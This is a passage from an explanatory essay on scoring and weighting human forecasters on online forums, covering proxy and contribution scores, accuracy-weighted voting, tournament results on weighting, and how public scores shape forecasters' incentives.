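Dee comes last by proxy score, although she was the only one who beat the crowd. The crowd forecast itself would get the best possible proxy score, so the score can never show that someone is worth listening to when the crowd disagrees. It can help a reader find a sensible person to consult about a question that has no crowd forecast. A site can also use it to score predictions about 2040, as long as it switches to real outcomes when they are known.

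Contribution scores can detect people like Dee, but only after events resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe these scores as the change in the crowd's accuracy when one person's forecasts are included. In their example, 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters say the same thing and one says something very different. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, while the other person may know something new.

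Suppose the 19 other forecasters say 30% and Olga says 90%, making the average 33%. If the event happens, her forecast improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.490 to 0.449. If it doesn't, her forecast worsens the score from 0.090 to 0.109. Including her improves the expected score whenever the true chance is above 31.5%.

Olga can therefore earn a good contribution score with a poor forecast. If the true chance is 40%, her forecast of 90% is off by 50 points and everyone else's is off by only 10, but hers still moves the average in the right direction. Traders can profit from exaggerated forecasts for much the same reason. A contribution score is useful for deciding whom to include in a crowd, but her relative score is more useful to someone who wants to rely on her alone.

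### Giving accurate people more votes

In a LessWrong discussion, a user suggested something similar to the Hacker News proposal to weight upvotes by each voter's record. People would earn "accuracy karma" through correct predictions, and it would make their posts and votes count for more. LessWrong already gives more voting power to users with more karma, but they earn it from other people's votes, so the system rewards being well received.

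Participants in the Hacker News discussion remembered a different system at Slashdot, an older technology news site, which occasionally gave randomly chosen users a few points to spend on rating comments. Other users then reviewed those ratings without knowing who had made them, which Slashdot called meta-moderation. Raters were more likely to get points again if the reviewers approved of their ratings. Meta-moderation is closer to a proxy score than to a track record, because it compares ratings with other readers' opinions and not with what happened. If readers generally prefer confident comments, the reviewers will approve of raters who also prefer them.

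Weighting by real outcomes avoids that problem but needs long records. Suppose 100 readers vote on which of two opposite predictions is right. Twenty of them choose correctly 60% of the time and the other eighty are guessing. All of them vote independently, and a coin toss settles ties:

| Whose votes count | Chance that the winning side is right |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 66% |
| The 20 with the best records after 25 resolved votes each | 66% |
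| The 20 with the best records after 100 resolved votes each | 74% |
| The 20 who really are better | 81% |

After 25 resolved votes each, only about nine of the 20 voters with the best records are actually among the better voters. The gain from choosing those 20 roughly equals the loss from ignoring the other 80. Counting everyone's votes, but giving somewhat more weight to people with the best records, would be a little more accurate. But an ordinary user could take years to cast even 25 votes on checkable predictions, because many upvotes go to jokes, questions and links. Karma based on accuracy would also let a record built on a few predictions affect how the site ranks everything else.

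### The measured gain from accuracy weights

Forecasts carry more information than votes, so accuracy weights have a better chance of working in a tournament. Himmelstein and colleagues tested them in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. They ranked forecasters using earlier questions, gave higher-ranked people more weight in the average, and scored the result on later questions. The Brier scores here are on the 0 to 2 scale:

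| Basis for the weights | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone equal) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Tests of reasoning, thinking style and knowledge | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Simple average of past accuracy | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Item response model of past accuracy | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Tests and item response model | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Every kind of weighting improved accuracy. The effect sizes, which divide the gain in accuracy by a measure of its spread, were 0.09 to 0.16 in the first season and 0.04 to 0.08 in the second. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The improvement looks more worthwhile in Brier scores, which fell by 7% to 13% in the first season and by 2% to 5% in the second.

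The gain was likely small because averaging had already cancelled most of the errors that differed from person to person, and weights do little about errors that good and bad forecasters share, such as missing a surprise. Errors in measuring skill probably weren't the main reason. Estimates of skill predicted later accuracy better in the second season, with correlations of up to 0.55 compared with 0.41 in the first, yet the weights helped less. The second-season test also had more forecasters (391, compared with 202), so averaging may have left even less for the weights to correct.

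The weights also favored the best forecasters only modestly. If they were proportional to rank, the best of 202 forecasters would have had about 1% of the total weight, twice an equal share. The Good Judgment Project selected much more strictly, and its market of superforecasters had a Brier score 20% lower than that of ordinary traders. It chose the superforecasters from thousands of people, which a small forum can't do.

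Himmelstein and colleagues conclude that any valid estimate of skill provided most of the benefit of weighting, and that elaborate methods added little. A site that wants to try weighting could therefore start with simple relative scores. It should compare the results with an unweighted average, because weighting Twitter users by their records hardly improved forecasts of World Cup matches.

### What people do when their scores are public

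Himmelstein and colleagues studied people who had joined a forecasting tournament. Forum users can choose whether and what to predict, and a public score may change both choices.

A plain Brier score rewards people for sticking to near-certainties, as Cy did. On a question whose true chance is 60%, even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.24, so someone with an average of 0.15 would expect to worsen it by answering. Scoring people relative to the crowd removes this incentive, because someone who correctly says 60% when the crowd says 40% can expect to beat the crowd's score by 0.04. People who know more than the crowd can then gain the most on difficult questions.

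Forecasters may still stay silent if the site displays an average. Suppose Fay has an average relative score of +0.05 over 100 forecasts. If she answers a question on which she expects to beat the crowd by 0.02, her average will probably fall slightly, to 0.0497, although her forecast would be useful to readers. Her total would rise from 5.00 to 5.02, so ranking people by totals encourages her to answer. But totals also reward people for posting constantly, so the site would need to group predictions about the same event.

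Another approach is to publish a fixed list of questions each month and score skipped questions as 0, as Metaculus does with missing days. People who expect to beat the crowd then give up points by skipping questions.

Fear of embarrassment may keep people from disagreeing with the crowd even when the scoring is fair. If Dee says 60% when the crowd says 20%, and the true chance is 60%, she gains on average but has a 40% chance of getting −0.32 as her first public score. Keeping short records private makes it safer for her to disagree.

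Proxy scores are especially risky to publish because people can get a perfect score by copying the crowd. If everyone copies the first few forecasts, the crowd forecast will reflect only what those few people knew. Witkowski and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether people exploit such weaknesses in practice. Hiding the crowd forecast at first, as Metaculus does on many questions, makes copying harder. Announcing that real outcomes will eventually replace the proxy scores also gives people less reason to copy.

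Users could also build up voting power by upvoting only safe predictions. To prevent this, the site could score each upvote like one of Hana's imaginary contracts, so that agreeing with the obvious earns almost nothing. On Slashdot, people didn't know how reviewers had scored them, and one participant in the Hacker News discussion thought this had made the system harder to game. Hidden weights would work for votes, but a forecaster's record has to be public for readers to use it.
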